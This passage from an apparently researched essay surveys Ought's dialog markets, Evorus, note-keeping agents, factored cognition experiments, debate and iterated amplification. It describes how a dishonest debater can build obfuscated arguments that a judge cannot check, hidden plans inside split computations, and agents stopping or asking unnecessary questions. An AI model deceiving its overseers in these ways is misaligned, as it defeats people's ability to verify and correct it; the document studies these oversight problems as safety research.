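The predictor nearly eliminates the gamble, but it underpays deletions by almost 40%, so helpers will make fewer of them. A standard correction from survey statistics could correct the average payment. The market would always pay the predicted 12 cents and, on assessed edits, add fifty times the shortfall, or $4 in this case. The standard deviation of the payment would then be 56 cents. But the correction is negative whenever the model has overvalued an edit, so some helpers would owe money.

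People would also learn to game the predictor. If long comments earn the most, helpers will write long comments, and length will stop being a sign of quality. Ought expected this and suggested paying for signals that help predict value, such as votes from people whose past votes were informative. It also noted that some edits make sense only together. For example, a deletion that prepares for a rewrite can look like vandalism on its own. Ought proposed judging such edits as a group or requiring an explanation.

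Even a careful assessment may not establish what an edit was worth. Ought suggested judging this indirectly, by asking which contributions helped most or how much worse off the payer would be without a given one. This is still difficult for Alice's holiday, because she can't know whether the note about rainfall helped until she has travelled, and even then she won't know where she would have gone without it.

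### Evorus, a deployed relative

There seems to be no published account of a running dialog market. Ought called the market a long-term project, though it thought a version with only human participants could probably work already. Ought's later experiments tested factored cognition instead.

*Evorus* (Huang, Chang and Bigham, 2018), a chat assistant from Carnegie Mellon University run jointly by crowd workers and bots, is the system closest to this approach to have reached the public. For each conversation, it recruited up to five workers from Mechanical Turk. Workers and chatbots proposed replies, workers and a separate bot voted on them, and the system sent the user any reply with enough votes. Workers earned a fixed number of points for each type of action, such as voting or proposing a successful reply, and the points became bonus pay, so the researchers didn't have to work out what each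 contribution was worth.

The voting bot followed an abstention rule much like the one in Ought's plan. A correct vote saved 600 points that a worker would otherwise have earned, and a wrong vote wasted about 889 points on average, so voting broke even when the bot was right about 60% of the time. Huang and colleagues estimated the best confidence threshold at 0.65 and chose a slightly more cautious 0.7.

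Eighty people held 281 conversations with Evorus. In the first phase of automation, bots supplied 12.44% of the replies that users received. A reply cost 14.2 cents on average, compared with 21.1 cents when workers ran the system alone. Huang and colleagues concluded from outside raters' scores that automation had not made conversations worse. The scores for satisfaction and comfort support this, but clarity fell from 4.04 to 3.74 on a five-point scale and responsiveness from 3.88 to 3.52. Only 100 conversations were rated, so it is hard to know how much weight to give these drops.

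The most successful chatbot in that phase ignored the conversation and picked stock phrases at random, such as "Thanks". Its proposals were accepted 42% of the time, compared with 31% to 33% for the other three chatbots and 72% for human workers. When Huang and colleagues later required two human votes for an automatic reply, a bot that reused past human answers did best. Light approval had favoured replies that were merely hard to object to, and any scheme that trains a model on quick votes could have the same problem.

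Evorus shows that bots can gradually take over part of a conversation, as Stuhlmüller had hoped, though only a small part. It did not test his central idea. Workers could note important facts on a board beside the chat, but the bots did not learn to do this. They worked from the chat log and produced only messages and votes.

### Agents that keep notes

By 2026, many language-model agents worked similarly to DALCA. An agent is a program in which a model repeatedly chooses actions, such as searching the web or running code. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude keep a directory of files between conversations. Its commands are similar to Stuhlmüller's. Claude can create, insert, replace, delete and rename, while DALCA could add, edit, delete and move.

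Claude's list also includes a command for viewing files, which DALCA did not need because f took the whole workspace as its input. An agent with more notes than it can read at once has to choose which to open. *AtomMem (2026)* makes reading one of the actions a model learns. It treats memory as a partially observable Markov decision process, meaning a series of choices by an agent that sees only part of its situation. Some of the dialog systems Stuhlmüller reviewed in 2017 used the same mathematics, but their designers had to specify the possible situations by hand.

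The biggest difference is that pretraining on other text gave language models enough skill to take useful notes when asked. Stuhlmüller knew that developers could first train a dialog model this way, but expected the learning problem to remain extremely difficult. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) reports that many systems manage memory through prompts alone, without special training. Developers could therefore build a working note-taker without a paid crowd or a large set of recorded workspaces.

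Training still helps. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions adopting a dog called Buddy and later another called Scout. An untrained model keeping notes on the conversation treated the second statement as a contradiction and deleted Buddy. The researchers trained one model to add, update or delete notes or leave them alone, and another to select relevant notes and answer questions from them. They considered it impractical to label every operation on the notes, as DALCA required, so they used reinforcement learning and rewarded the first model when the second model's answer matched the known one. The training set had only 152 questions.

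Their comparison is nevertheless fairly favorable to DALCA's original plan of imitating steps. The systems answered questions about very long conversations, and another language model graded the answers. With a small Llama model, a system that relied on prompts scored 45.7, and reinforcement learning raised this to 62.7. A version that imitated steps generated by GPT-5 scored 58.8. With a Qwen model, imitation and reinforcement learning nearly tied, at 61.1 and 61.5. Imitating recorded steps thus achieved most of the improvement, although the steps came from a stronger model.

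These results concern remembering facts, and the reward depends on having a correct answer to compare with. *Memory as a Controlled Process (2026)* trains an agent to decide when to retrieve, merge or forget notes, using only whether each task succeeded or failed. But Alice's holiday question has no agreed test of success either, so training an agent on it this way would face the same problem the market did, of deciding which notes had helped.

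Evidence on abstention comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic took this as a sign of some calibration, but cautioned that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude classified 35% of the stops as offering the user a choice between approaches and 11% as seeking approval. DALCA's WAIT covers such stops too, but they don't show that a model can detect when a step is beyond its ability.

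The machine's share of the work seems to have grown as Stuhlmüller expected. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Outside the company, new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving every step to intervening when they saw a reason, which is how DALCA's human helpers were supposed to work.

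But these interruptions come from the user, whereas DALCA's helpers would have been other people, some of them experts. A programmer can often tell when an agent has misunderstood the code. But Alice asked for help because she did not know where to go, so she may have trouble noticing that something is missing from the notes.

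## Splitting a question into small isolated pieces

In Stuhlmüller's plan for dialogs, a helper could read the whole workspace, but in factored cognition a worker sees only her own question and has about 15 minutes. This keeps anyone from building up thoughts that aren't written down.

Ought introduced the idea with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes, a person with a computer can look up facts and weigh a few considerations, but she can't learn an unfamiliar field of physics. She then gets 100 assistants who are copies of her. They also have 15 minutes each, but they run so fast that she sees their answers immediately. Each assistant gets 100 assistants too. The resulting tree contains 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours of work, though nobody in it has thought for more than 15 minutes.

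### How the tree works

Each sub-question opens a new workspace for a different worker, who knows only the question and the answers to any further sub-questions they ask. Workers also divide their workspace's budget among their sub-questions, which limits how large the tree of questions can grow.

Plain text messages would be too limited for many tasks. For example, a worker who wants to know why the hero of a novel crashed his car can't paste the whole novel into a sub-question. Messages can therefore contain pointers, which are references to other messages. The next worker opens the parts she needs and can pass the pointer on without reading the rest.

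Ought described the system with two functions. A context, c, is a frozen copy of a workspace. The human policy, H, takes a context and returns an action, so a = H(c). It has no memory, which means that the action depends only on what the context contains. The transition function, T, takes the context and the action and returns a set of new contexts:

T(c, a) = {c₁, c₂, …}

If the action is to ask a sub-question, T returns two contexts: the parent workspace with a reference to the sub-question added, and a new workspace that holds the sub-question. Applying H and then T repeatedly grows the tree. Writing H as a single function treats all workers as interchangeable, which Ought admitted is false.

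### Counting the cells of a frog

One of the sample questions in Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) asks how many cells there are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a frog about 8 mm long. The suggested split is to divide the volume of the frog by the volume of a cell. Suppose that the first worker can pay for five more workspaces and gives three to the frog's volume and two to the cell's. With illustrative figures, the tree might look like this:

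| Workspace | Question | Budget | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | How many cells are in an adult *P. amauensis*? | 5 | 2 to 48 million, probably about 10 million |
| A1 | What is the volume of an adult *P. amauensis*? | 3 | 16 to 48 cubic millimetres |
| A1.1 | How long is an adult *P. amauensis*? | 1 | 8 mm |
| A1.2 | How wide and high is a frog 8 mm long? | 1 | 2 to 4 mm wide, 2 to 3 mm high |
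| A2 | What is the volume of a cell in this frog? | 2 | 1,000 to 8,000 cubic micrometres |
| A2.1 | How wide is a typical frog cell? | 1 | 10 to 20 micrometres |

The worker in A1 multiplies length, width and height and assumes that a frog fills half of the resulting box. That gives 8 × 2 × 2 ÷ 2 = 16 cubic millimetres at the low end and 8 × 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 48 at the high end. The worker in A2 treats a cell as a cube. A cubic millimetre holds a billion cubic micrometres. The root worker gets the lowest count by dividing the smallest frog by the largest cell, which gives 16 billion ÷ 8,000 = 2 million. The highest count is 48 billion ÷ 1,000 = 48 million. Her best guess is the geometric mean of the two counts, about 10 million.

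If she had paired the smallest frog with the smallest cell, her "low" estimate would have been 16 million and her "high" one 6 million, and she would have noticed the mistake. Other mistakes are harder to catch. Part of a frog's volume is fluid outside its cells, so splitting the question this way overstates the number of cells. The worker who estimates the frog's volume can't point this out, because she doesn't know that anyone is counting cells.

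### Running an algorithm and finding one

Some tasks split up neatly. To add a long list of numbers, a worker checks whether the list is empty, takes the first number, asks someone for the sum of the rest, and adds the two. No worker has to see the whole list. Ought argued that a tree of workers can run any algorithm, because the workers can act as the interpreter of a programming language, each applying one rule.

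Ought (2018) reported a demonstration of software that records how people answer questions and reuses their steps. The demonstration used the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation. After someone had worked through two small expressions, the software could handle every later one automatically, including expressions that loop forever.

This doesn't show that the tree can think, because an interpreter runs a program that somebody has already written. Ought drew the same distinction. If the tree fails at a problem, it will be because people working in short, separate turns couldn't come up with the right program, not because the tree couldn't run it.

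Ought responded by making the search for a method part of the tree. A worker can ask "What approach should we take to this problem?" and then ask someone else to carry out the approach. A larger budget for the first question may change the whole plan. Workers can also ask how best to search for approaches, so the methods themselves can improve. But someone still has to decide, in 15 minutes and without help, how to split the topmost question about approaches.

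Splitting was also difficult for language models of the time. Ought trained GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, on examples of how people split estimation questions like the one about the frog. The model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time, and even that required examples in a very rigid format. The match rate may understate the model's ability, since most such questions have several sensible splits.

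### Programming in relay

Between September and November 2018, Ought tested how much people could achieve in short turns (Goldhaber and Evans, *Solving math problems by relay*, 2020). It recruited 103 volunteer programmers to work on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require both an insight and a working program. Each person worked for ten minutes in a shared document and code editor, then handed over to someone who had not seen the work.

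The players worked for a total of 48 hours, starting 40 problems and solving four. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. But the experiment had no control group, and the players were spread across so many problems that only 25 had a chain of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players.

The longest chain had 41 players and made good progress, but a faulty line of code survived to the end because ten minutes was too short to understand the program and find the mistake. One player recalled opening a ten-page document and spending the entire turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a job that could be done in ten minutes without understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

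Players also began to label their notes so that others could tell what to skip, and some spent their turns just tidying up. This suggests that people can learn to prepare work for strangers, though doing so uses some of the same ten minutes.

Players in the relay worked one after another and could see the whole problem, so the experiment tested short turns rather than isolation. Goldhaber later said he couldn't tell whether the poor results came from the choice of problems, the teams or the software, and that the results supported no firm conclusion about factored cognition.

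### Checking experts instead of doing the work

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking participants to split up tasks and complete them, because any interesting task seemed to need an enormous tree of subtasks. Participants would instead split up the work of checking answers, an approach Ought called factored evaluation. For example, they would decide which of two lists of the nouns in a sentence was better, rather than write a list themselves. Checking is often easier than solving, as with a Sudoku. Factored evaluation also lets an expert reach an answer in any way, including by intuition.

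Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* explains the method with a decision about laser eye surgery. One expert says the risk of complications outweighs the benefits, and another says the operation will pay for itself within ten years. The person asking can't tell who is right. But if two experts each list the factors mentioned in the ten most relevant Reddit posts, she can read the posts and see which list is accurate. Once she has settled a few questions like this, she can judge which factors matter, then how surgery and glasses compare on them, and eventually which to choose.

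In its experiments, Ought created a gap in knowledge between experts and judges by asking the judges to assess answers about a text they had not read. For example, the question might be what a reviewer for the music magazine Pitchfork thought of an album. Two experts read the review and gave different answers, one honest and one meant to mislead. The judge could read no more than 650 characters and ask up to six questions. Each question went to a new judge, who had to choose between the experts' answers to it and could ask further questions. The experts could make misleading arguments but could not invent quotes.

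By October 2019 Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. One tree, with 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments shared among 22 participants, ran for more than two months without producing a verdict on the original question. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest. It had also expected good ways of questioning the experts to emerge as people played, but many of the participants' strategies depended on the rules of the game or on the peculiarities of album reviews.

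### One step of an argument at a time

The film-review experiment that Ought reported in January 2020 used a simpler design, in which nobody asked questions. An expert read a review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim with sub-claims, and each sub-claim with quotes. A second expert added quotes that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence shown. An argument passed only if every step passed.

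The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Ought also tested a version with only the claim and a version with quotes but no sub-claims. It collected 2,722 judgments in total. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance.

With the full arguments, Ought could reach 69% accuracy by accepting 10 of the 24 true claims and just one of the 25 false ones. Rejecting everything would have scored 51%. Arguments without sub-claims reached 65%, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra level of splitting helped. Ought also chose the settings after seeing the data, and other settings gave clearly worse results:

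| Judgment used for each step | Needed to pass | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (close to the lowest) | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Median | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

The settings mattered so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step. The rule that every step must pass also makes it hard for true claims to be accepted, since an argument fails if judges wrongly reject even one step.

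Some false claims passed because the evidence against them was spread over the whole review. One such claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The first expert supported it with quotes in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". Various other remarks, including a mention that one of them had finished college, made clear that the reviewer was describing immature adults. But the second expert could quote only 200 characters of text, and no excerpt that short was enough to show this.

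In another case, the sub-claims showed that a reviewer was pleased that a film was spreading despite a ban in China. The main claim was that the reviewer was pleased that its political message was spreading, but the review praised the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges missed the leap, and the second expert had no sentence to quote that would have exposed it. Ought concluded that many steps were still too complex and suggested building larger trees and allowing rebuttals to include explanations.

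These results are only weak evidence against factored cognition, because the trees were tiny and the methods were new. They are also only weak evidence for it, because Ought employees who knew the study's purpose wrote the claims and arguments together and picked claims that suited two levels of support.

### What small steps may leave out

Some objections concern thinking that seems to require one person to work for a long time. A student who reaches the middle of a mathematics textbook has solved many easier problems and picked up concepts and habits, but a worker who sees only a problem from the middle has none of this background. Ought considered this a particularly hard case and suggested that workers could turn the relevant parts of the textbook into a detailed record of what each statement means, which others could then ask questions about.

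That would take a vast amount of work. Ought was willing to let the work grow exponentially because it planned to distil the tree into a model rather than run the tree itself. It compared the project to early symbolic AI, which also tried to make reasoning explicit, and saw its willingness to accept so much work as its main advantage. But if symbolic AI failed because nobody could write down the right concepts, doing more work will not be enough.

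Insight may be harder still. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* compares HCH, an idealised, very large tree of people who consult one another, with the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was known for sudden solutions he could not explain. In one puzzle, the houses on a street are numbered from 1 to n, with n between 50 and 500, and the numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as those to its right. A tree could find n and the house by giving each worker one value of n to check. The solution is house 204 on a street of 288. Ramanujan saw at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and he gave one that produces the solutions for streets of every length.

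A tree of workers, each answering a small piece of the question, might match an individual thinker by studying how that kind of mind works and then reproducing its method. Nobody knows how much effort this would take, and it could grow much faster than the thinker's own.

People often recall relevant knowledge without being asked, and splitting a question can also prevent this. Someone estimating the frog's cells alone might suddenly remember the fluid between them. In the tree, the person who knows about the fluid may be answering a question about the animal's length. The root worker could ask "What might this estimate have missed?", but would have to explain the whole estimate, which might take more than 15 minutes for a large problem. Many hard decisions do look easy to divide, though. Someone choosing where to live could have copies of herself compare safety, prices and walkability in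 every neighbourhood of hundreds of cities, far more than she could check alone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubted the larger plan these trees were meant to be part of. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and Ought board member, had proposed building powerful and trustworthy AI by combining many copies of a weaker system. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's answers to individual objections seemed to make other difficulties worse. He could not see one consistent set of choices that would make the whole plan work.

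Yudkowsky also denied that a system made of well-meaning parts must be well-meaning. In the version that MIRI published, his example is a group of agents who jointly carry out Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks. None of them understands the method, so none can tell whether the result will do good or harm. A commenter on the relay experiment suggested the more modest requirement that each unit work only on the question it receives and send all its messages in plain language that an operator can read. This would make a hidden plan easier to spot if the messages described it, but would help much less if each message were just a number in a long calculation.

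Christiano offered AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human Go players, as a model of how amplification could work. AlphaGo searches through possible moves and trains a network to predict what the search will find. Yudkowsky replied that people understand AlphaGo's search algorithm. The strength of the comparison therefore depends on how good the procedure for splitting questions is, and people don't understand any procedure for general thinking as well as they understand AlphaGo's search.

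Wei Dai, another critic, questioned whether workers who see only small pieces of a task could learn to be corrigible. A corrigible system accepts correction and doesn't mislead the people in charge of it. Corrigibility seems to depend on seeing the wider situation. For example, a worker asked to make a paragraph more persuasive can't tell whether it belongs to a school lesson or a fraud. Christiano took the concern seriously and awarded $5,000 for Dai's post and the surrounding discussion, according to *Prize for probable problems*.

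### Flaws that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* (2020) that splitting up an argument often fails as a way to check it, because no one can find the bad step. They were studying debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a less knowledgeable person decides who is right. They used people as debaters and gave them physics problems.

Their simplest construction uses formal logic. Let F be a false claim, and let A be some other statement that has a 50% chance of being true. The dishonest debater argues:

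1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these steps is wrong. If A is false, it is step 1, and step 2 counts as true because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. If A is true, it is step 2. The debater then defends each step in the same way, using new statements B and C:

- 1.1. If B, then A.
- 1.2. If statement 1.1 is true, then A.
- 2.1. If C, then step 2.
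- 2.2. If statement 2.1 is true, then step 2.

Again, exactly one of the four is wrong. Each round doubles the number of statements, so after ten rounds there are 1,024, of which 1,023 are true. A judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding the false one. The honest debater knows that F is false but can't help the judge, because finding the flaw would require knowing whether A, B, C and all the others are true.

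Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. It also occurs in ordinary language. The dishonest debater picks a relevant sub-claim that would have about a 50% chance of being true even if the main answer were wrong, argues from it, and repeats the process. As far as they could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

A judge can't reject arguments just for being long and fragile, since honest ones may be too. Barnes and Christiano compared two honest arguments that each had about 30 nodes when less than half of the tree was complete, and the honest debater often needed the judge to be at least 99% confident in a step. Experts may also know from long experience that an answer is right but have no short argument that a layperson could follow. For example, a physicist may feel that an approach to a problem will get messy but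 be unable to justify this to the judge.

The problem affects factored cognition even when nobody is trying to deceive. A split may include a sub-question that the workers can't answer correctly. The resulting tree can look just like a good one unless somebody examines all of it.

Earlier theoretical results on debate were more encouraging because they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Under that assumption, a judge with limited time could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, the judge can trust only conclusions about problems in MA. These problems have short proofs that a judge can check quickly, so the debaters could just write out the whole argument.

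*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that writing out an argument in full is often impossible, because an argument that is short in a form another AI can judge may be far too long in a form a person can judge. A useful protocol therefore has to explore only part of the longer version.

Prover-estimator debate, a protocol from June 2025, is designed to do this without requiring anyone to locate the flaw. One system, the prover, splits its claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability. The prover must then say whether a probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. In the logic example, the estimator can give steps 1 and 2 each a 50% probability. The prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it can't show that these figures are wrong, and steps that are only 50% likely can't establish F with confidence.

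The guarantee depends on the honest argument being stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn its conclusion. Many long arguments aren't stable. If an argument needs a thousand independent steps and each is 99.9% likely to hold, the chance that all hold is only 37%. The protocol therefore handles many dishonest arguments but doesn't help with an honest one that is just as long and fragile, and Barnes and Christiano had found that honest arguments often are.

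### Splitting without isolation

Language models let researchers test splitting without recruiting workers. EleutherAI, a research collective that builds open language models, gave GPT-3 nested arithmetic expressions and compared direct answers with answers worked out one operation at a time. With one level of nesting, GPT-3 got 15% right directly and 66% in steps. With two levels, the figures were 4% and 39%, and with three they were under 2% directly and 17% in steps. Splitting helped at every level, but accuracy still fell quickly as nesting increased, because one wrong step can make the final answer wrong.

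The correct split was obvious here, so the test measured only how well the model carried out the steps. The test also doesn't show that the steps have to be isolated. A reasoning model also works through small steps, but it writes them in a single chain of thought that it can look back over. This lets it return to an early assumption when a later result looks odd, which none of the 15-minute workers could do for the frog.

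Isolation is still useful when the material is too long for one model to read, or when somebody wants to check a step without reading everything else. But the person who writes each question has to anticipate everything the next worker will need to know.

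## Training one model to replace the whole process

A large tree of workers is too slow to run every time someone has a question. In the thought experiment where each person has 100 assistants, a single answer takes about 2,500 hours of work. Ought therefore planned to distil such trees into a single fast model.

### How much of the tree to automate

In the 2018 talk that Ought published, Stuhlmüller started with the simplest kind of automation, reusing earlier work. Software stores each workspace with the action a person took in it, and repeats that action whenever an identical workspace comes up. Programmers call this memoization. It works best when each worker sees very little, because a short question such as "Is this list empty?" is much more likely to recur word for word than two pages of someone's notes. The drawback is that the software also repeats any mistakes it has stored.

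A more ambitious option is to train a model to imitate the workers in workspaces it has never seen. Stuhlmüller did not expect any model to do this for all questions soon, so the model would also have to judge when to abstain. He wanted very few false positives, where the model acts when it should have abstained, because one inappropriate action can lead to a series of others.

Even a low error rate matters in a long chain. A model that gets 1% of its steps wrong has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, if the errors are independent. To have a 90% chance, it could get only about 0.1% of its steps wrong. Letting the model abstain can help a lot. If it leaves the ten hardest steps to people and gets 0.1% of the other 90 wrong, it has a 91% chance of making no mistakes. But it has to identify which ten steps are the hardest. Ought had used the slow-judgment project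 to study this kind of calibration, and Stuhlmüller said in the talk that making even non-trivial predictions had proved difficult.

A reliable model still doesn't make big trees practical. If it does 90% of the work in the tree of 10,101 people, about 1,010 people still have to put in their 15 minutes. If everyone at the bottom of that tree gets 100 assistants of their own, the tree grows to 1,010,101 people. The 10% that the model can't handle then takes about 101,000 people and 25,000 hours, which is ten times the work the smaller tree would take with no automation.

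Stuhlmüller concluded that a model would have to replace whole branches. It would take the question at the top of a branch and give the answer the branch would have produced. It would also have to learn this from a manageable number of examples, a problem he set aside in the talk.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

Christiano's proposal for replacing branches is called iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. It never builds the large tree. A person works with copies of the current model, a new model learns to match the answers they produce together, and the process repeats:

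```
A = untrained model
repeat:
    overseer = a person who can put questions to copies of A
    A = a model trained to match the overseer's answers
```

If H is the person and Aₙ is the model after n rounds, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of the proposal, uses the example of a personal assistant. The first model learns to write emails and arrange meetings the way H would. H then has one copy of this model schedule a client's team meetings, another order lunch and a third balance the client's budget. She combines the results into better decisions than she could have made alone in the same time. The second model learns to make those decisions directly, and H uses copies of it as her helpers in the next round.

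Two features of the algorithm confused readers of the summary. One reader asked how it could start from an untrained model, whose help would be worthless. Another answered that H can ignore useless helpers, so the first round trains the model on H's own answers. H is always the human, and only her helpers change between rounds, but a third reader thought the combined system should take her place after each round.

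If H has two helpers and the initial helpers are useless, the model after n rounds imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. After ten rounds, that is 1,023 people, who would do about 256 hours of work in total at 15 minutes each. Nobody has to assemble this group, because one person can produce a training example in any round by working for 15 minutes and calling the model twice.

The procedure resembles AlphaGo's, in which a network learns to predict the results of its own search. In AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned without human games, training can continue until searching no longer changes the network's predictions. IDA replaces the search with a person's decisions about what to ask and how to combine the answers, and only these decisions define what counts as a good answer.

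### HCH, the ideal behind it

Christiano called the ideal version of this arrangement HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". The name contains itself because the arrangement does. It can be defined step by step:

- HCH₀ is a person answering alone.
- HCHₙ₊₁ is the same person answering with the option of putting questions to HCHₙ.

As n grows without limit, this approaches HCH, which Christiano thought in 2016 was the best available precise definition of a person's considered judgment. In ThinkAgain, the app used for the slow-judgment project, a slow judgment was whatever a player believed after a few minutes, whereas HCH is what the same player would say with unlimited help from copies of herself. Nobody can observe HCH, so developers can't measure how close a trained model comes to it.

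A model trained by IDA can differ from HCH for two reasons. Training stops after a finite number of rounds, and the model copies the overseer imperfectly in each round. The imperfect copying is more worrying because the errors can build up. Suppose each answer depends on two sub-answers, one wrong sub-answer makes it wrong, and each round adds a 1% chance of a new mistake. After n rounds, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99 to the power of 2ⁿ − 1, which is 73% after five rounds and 28% after seven. Training a fast model therefore avoids the computation needed to run a large tree, but not necessarily the tree's unreliability. To keep errors from building up, the person has to notice bad sub-answers, or the model has to keep improving on easy questions while it learns harder ones.

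Safety also depends on the copying. The summary lists three conditions that seem necessary for IDA to succeed: training must preserve what H cares about, combining many copies must not introduce new aims, and at least some people must be able to use such help to become more capable without limit. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) thought making the training step safe was the hardest part of the approach.

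### Five tasks in 2018

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested IDA on five small algorithmic problems. The easiest to follow uses a permutation, a rule that sends 64 items to 64 places, one to each place. The model has to work out where an item ends up after the rule is applied a given number of times, up to 63.

To find where an item ends up after 13 applications, the expert asks the model where it is after six, asks where an item starting there would be after six more, and looks up the last move itself. The model first learns to answer questions about two or three applications, which the expert can answer without help by looking up each move. The expert can then use the model to answer questions about four to seven applications, then eight to 15, 16 to 31 and finally 32 to 63.

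The expert was a short program rather than a person. As OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explained, all five problems have known direct solutions, which the researchers pretended not to know. They gave the program only a way to split each question:

| Task | Question | How the expert splits it | Calls to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is x after k applications? | Two halves, plus one application if k is odd | 7,000 |
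| Sequential assignments | What is x, if x = f(y, z)? | Find y, find z, look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of f add up to over all codes of a given pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to x's group? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first stop on the way, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

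Four processes ran at the same time. In the first, the expert answered sampled questions with the main model's help, and the software recorded the expert's decisions. In the second, another model learned to imitate those decisions. In the third, this imitation took the expert's place and answered many more questions, again with the main model's help, which is why the table shows so few calls to the expert. In the fourth, the main model learned to give the resulting answers directly. The problems started at size 8, and the researchers increased the size whenever the model could predict at least 85% of its training answers.

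Christiano and colleagues compared IDA with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model saw the correct answers. IDA solved all five tasks and was at worst modestly slower. It used about twice as much computation per question because the system had to generate its own training answers. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while IDA needed only the splits counted in the table.

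The errors did not grow out of control. The model always lagged slightly behind the expert-and-model team it was imitating, and the team was slightly less accurate on harder questions than the model was on the easier ones the team used to answer them. But the model's accuracy on the easy questions quickly approached 100%, so the team could rely on those answers when working on harder questions. Some of the methods for splitting questions also included checks. In the shortest-path task, the expert compared two candidates for the first stop and kept the one closer to the destination. When sub-answers contradicted each other, the expert could return a question mark instead of a guess.

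These results show that a model can learn from a target that it helps to produce, without seeing correct answers to the hard questions. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not test whether people can split interesting questions into smaller ones. The expert also got instant, correct answers to the smallest questions, such as where the permutation sends a single item, while a worker estimating the volume of a frog has no source of such answers.

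### What one model can't absorb

*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) describes the training examples that IDA needs as the two parts of a recursive procedure. People answer the easiest questions (the base case) and demonstrate how to break a hard question into easier ones (the recursive step).

Evans and colleagues used multiplication as an example. The model first learns products of single digits and multiplication by 10. It also learns to split a problem such as 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and then split those further. In principle, after enough rounds of training, it could answer 79,332 × 2,927 at once. But they pointed out that a small standard network can't learn to multiply large numbers in a single pass even when it trains on correct answers. Training on its own answers would usually be harder still.

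A larger network would not always solve the problem, because in general no single call to a model can reproduce an exponentially large tree of calls. Evans and colleagues thought that IDA could still be useful where an approximation is good enough. AlphaZero, a later program that also learned chess, did not learn to play perfectly, but its network plays impressively by human standards and even better when combined with search.

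Evans and colleagues proposed three projects. One would train a model on school mathematics with problems such as "Let j = -5 - 28. Is j/6*(-14) a composite number?" This problem splits naturally into finding j (−33), evaluating the expression (77), and checking whether the result is composite (it is, since 77 = 7 × 11). The best ordinary model got 76% of test problems right when they resembled its training problems, but only 50% when they involved quantities outside the range it had trained on. Evans and colleagues expected splitting to help most with these out-of-range problems. Another project would train a model on the internal steps of computer programs, to see which computations it could learn to shortcut.

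The remaining project studied how to choose between a quick answer and a slow one. After IDA training, a developer has both a model that answers directly and a procedure that splits the question and calls the model many times. If the model is well calibrated, the system can give the direct answer when the model's confidence is high and run the slow procedure otherwise. This would limit the damage from the model copying the slow procedure imperfectly, as long as its confidence is lower on the questions it has learned badly.

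Evans and colleagues were not working on any of these projects in June 2019, and knew of only one published implementation of IDA, the one by Christiano and colleagues.

### Summarising whole books

In the next large test, OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise novels far too long for it to read at once. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, or word fragments, but the training books averaged more than 100,000 words.

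A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until only one summary was left. If each round shortened the text tenfold, a book of 100,000 words would become 10,000 words, then 1,000 and then 100. The model's input also included earlier summaries from the same level, which covered some of the story so far.

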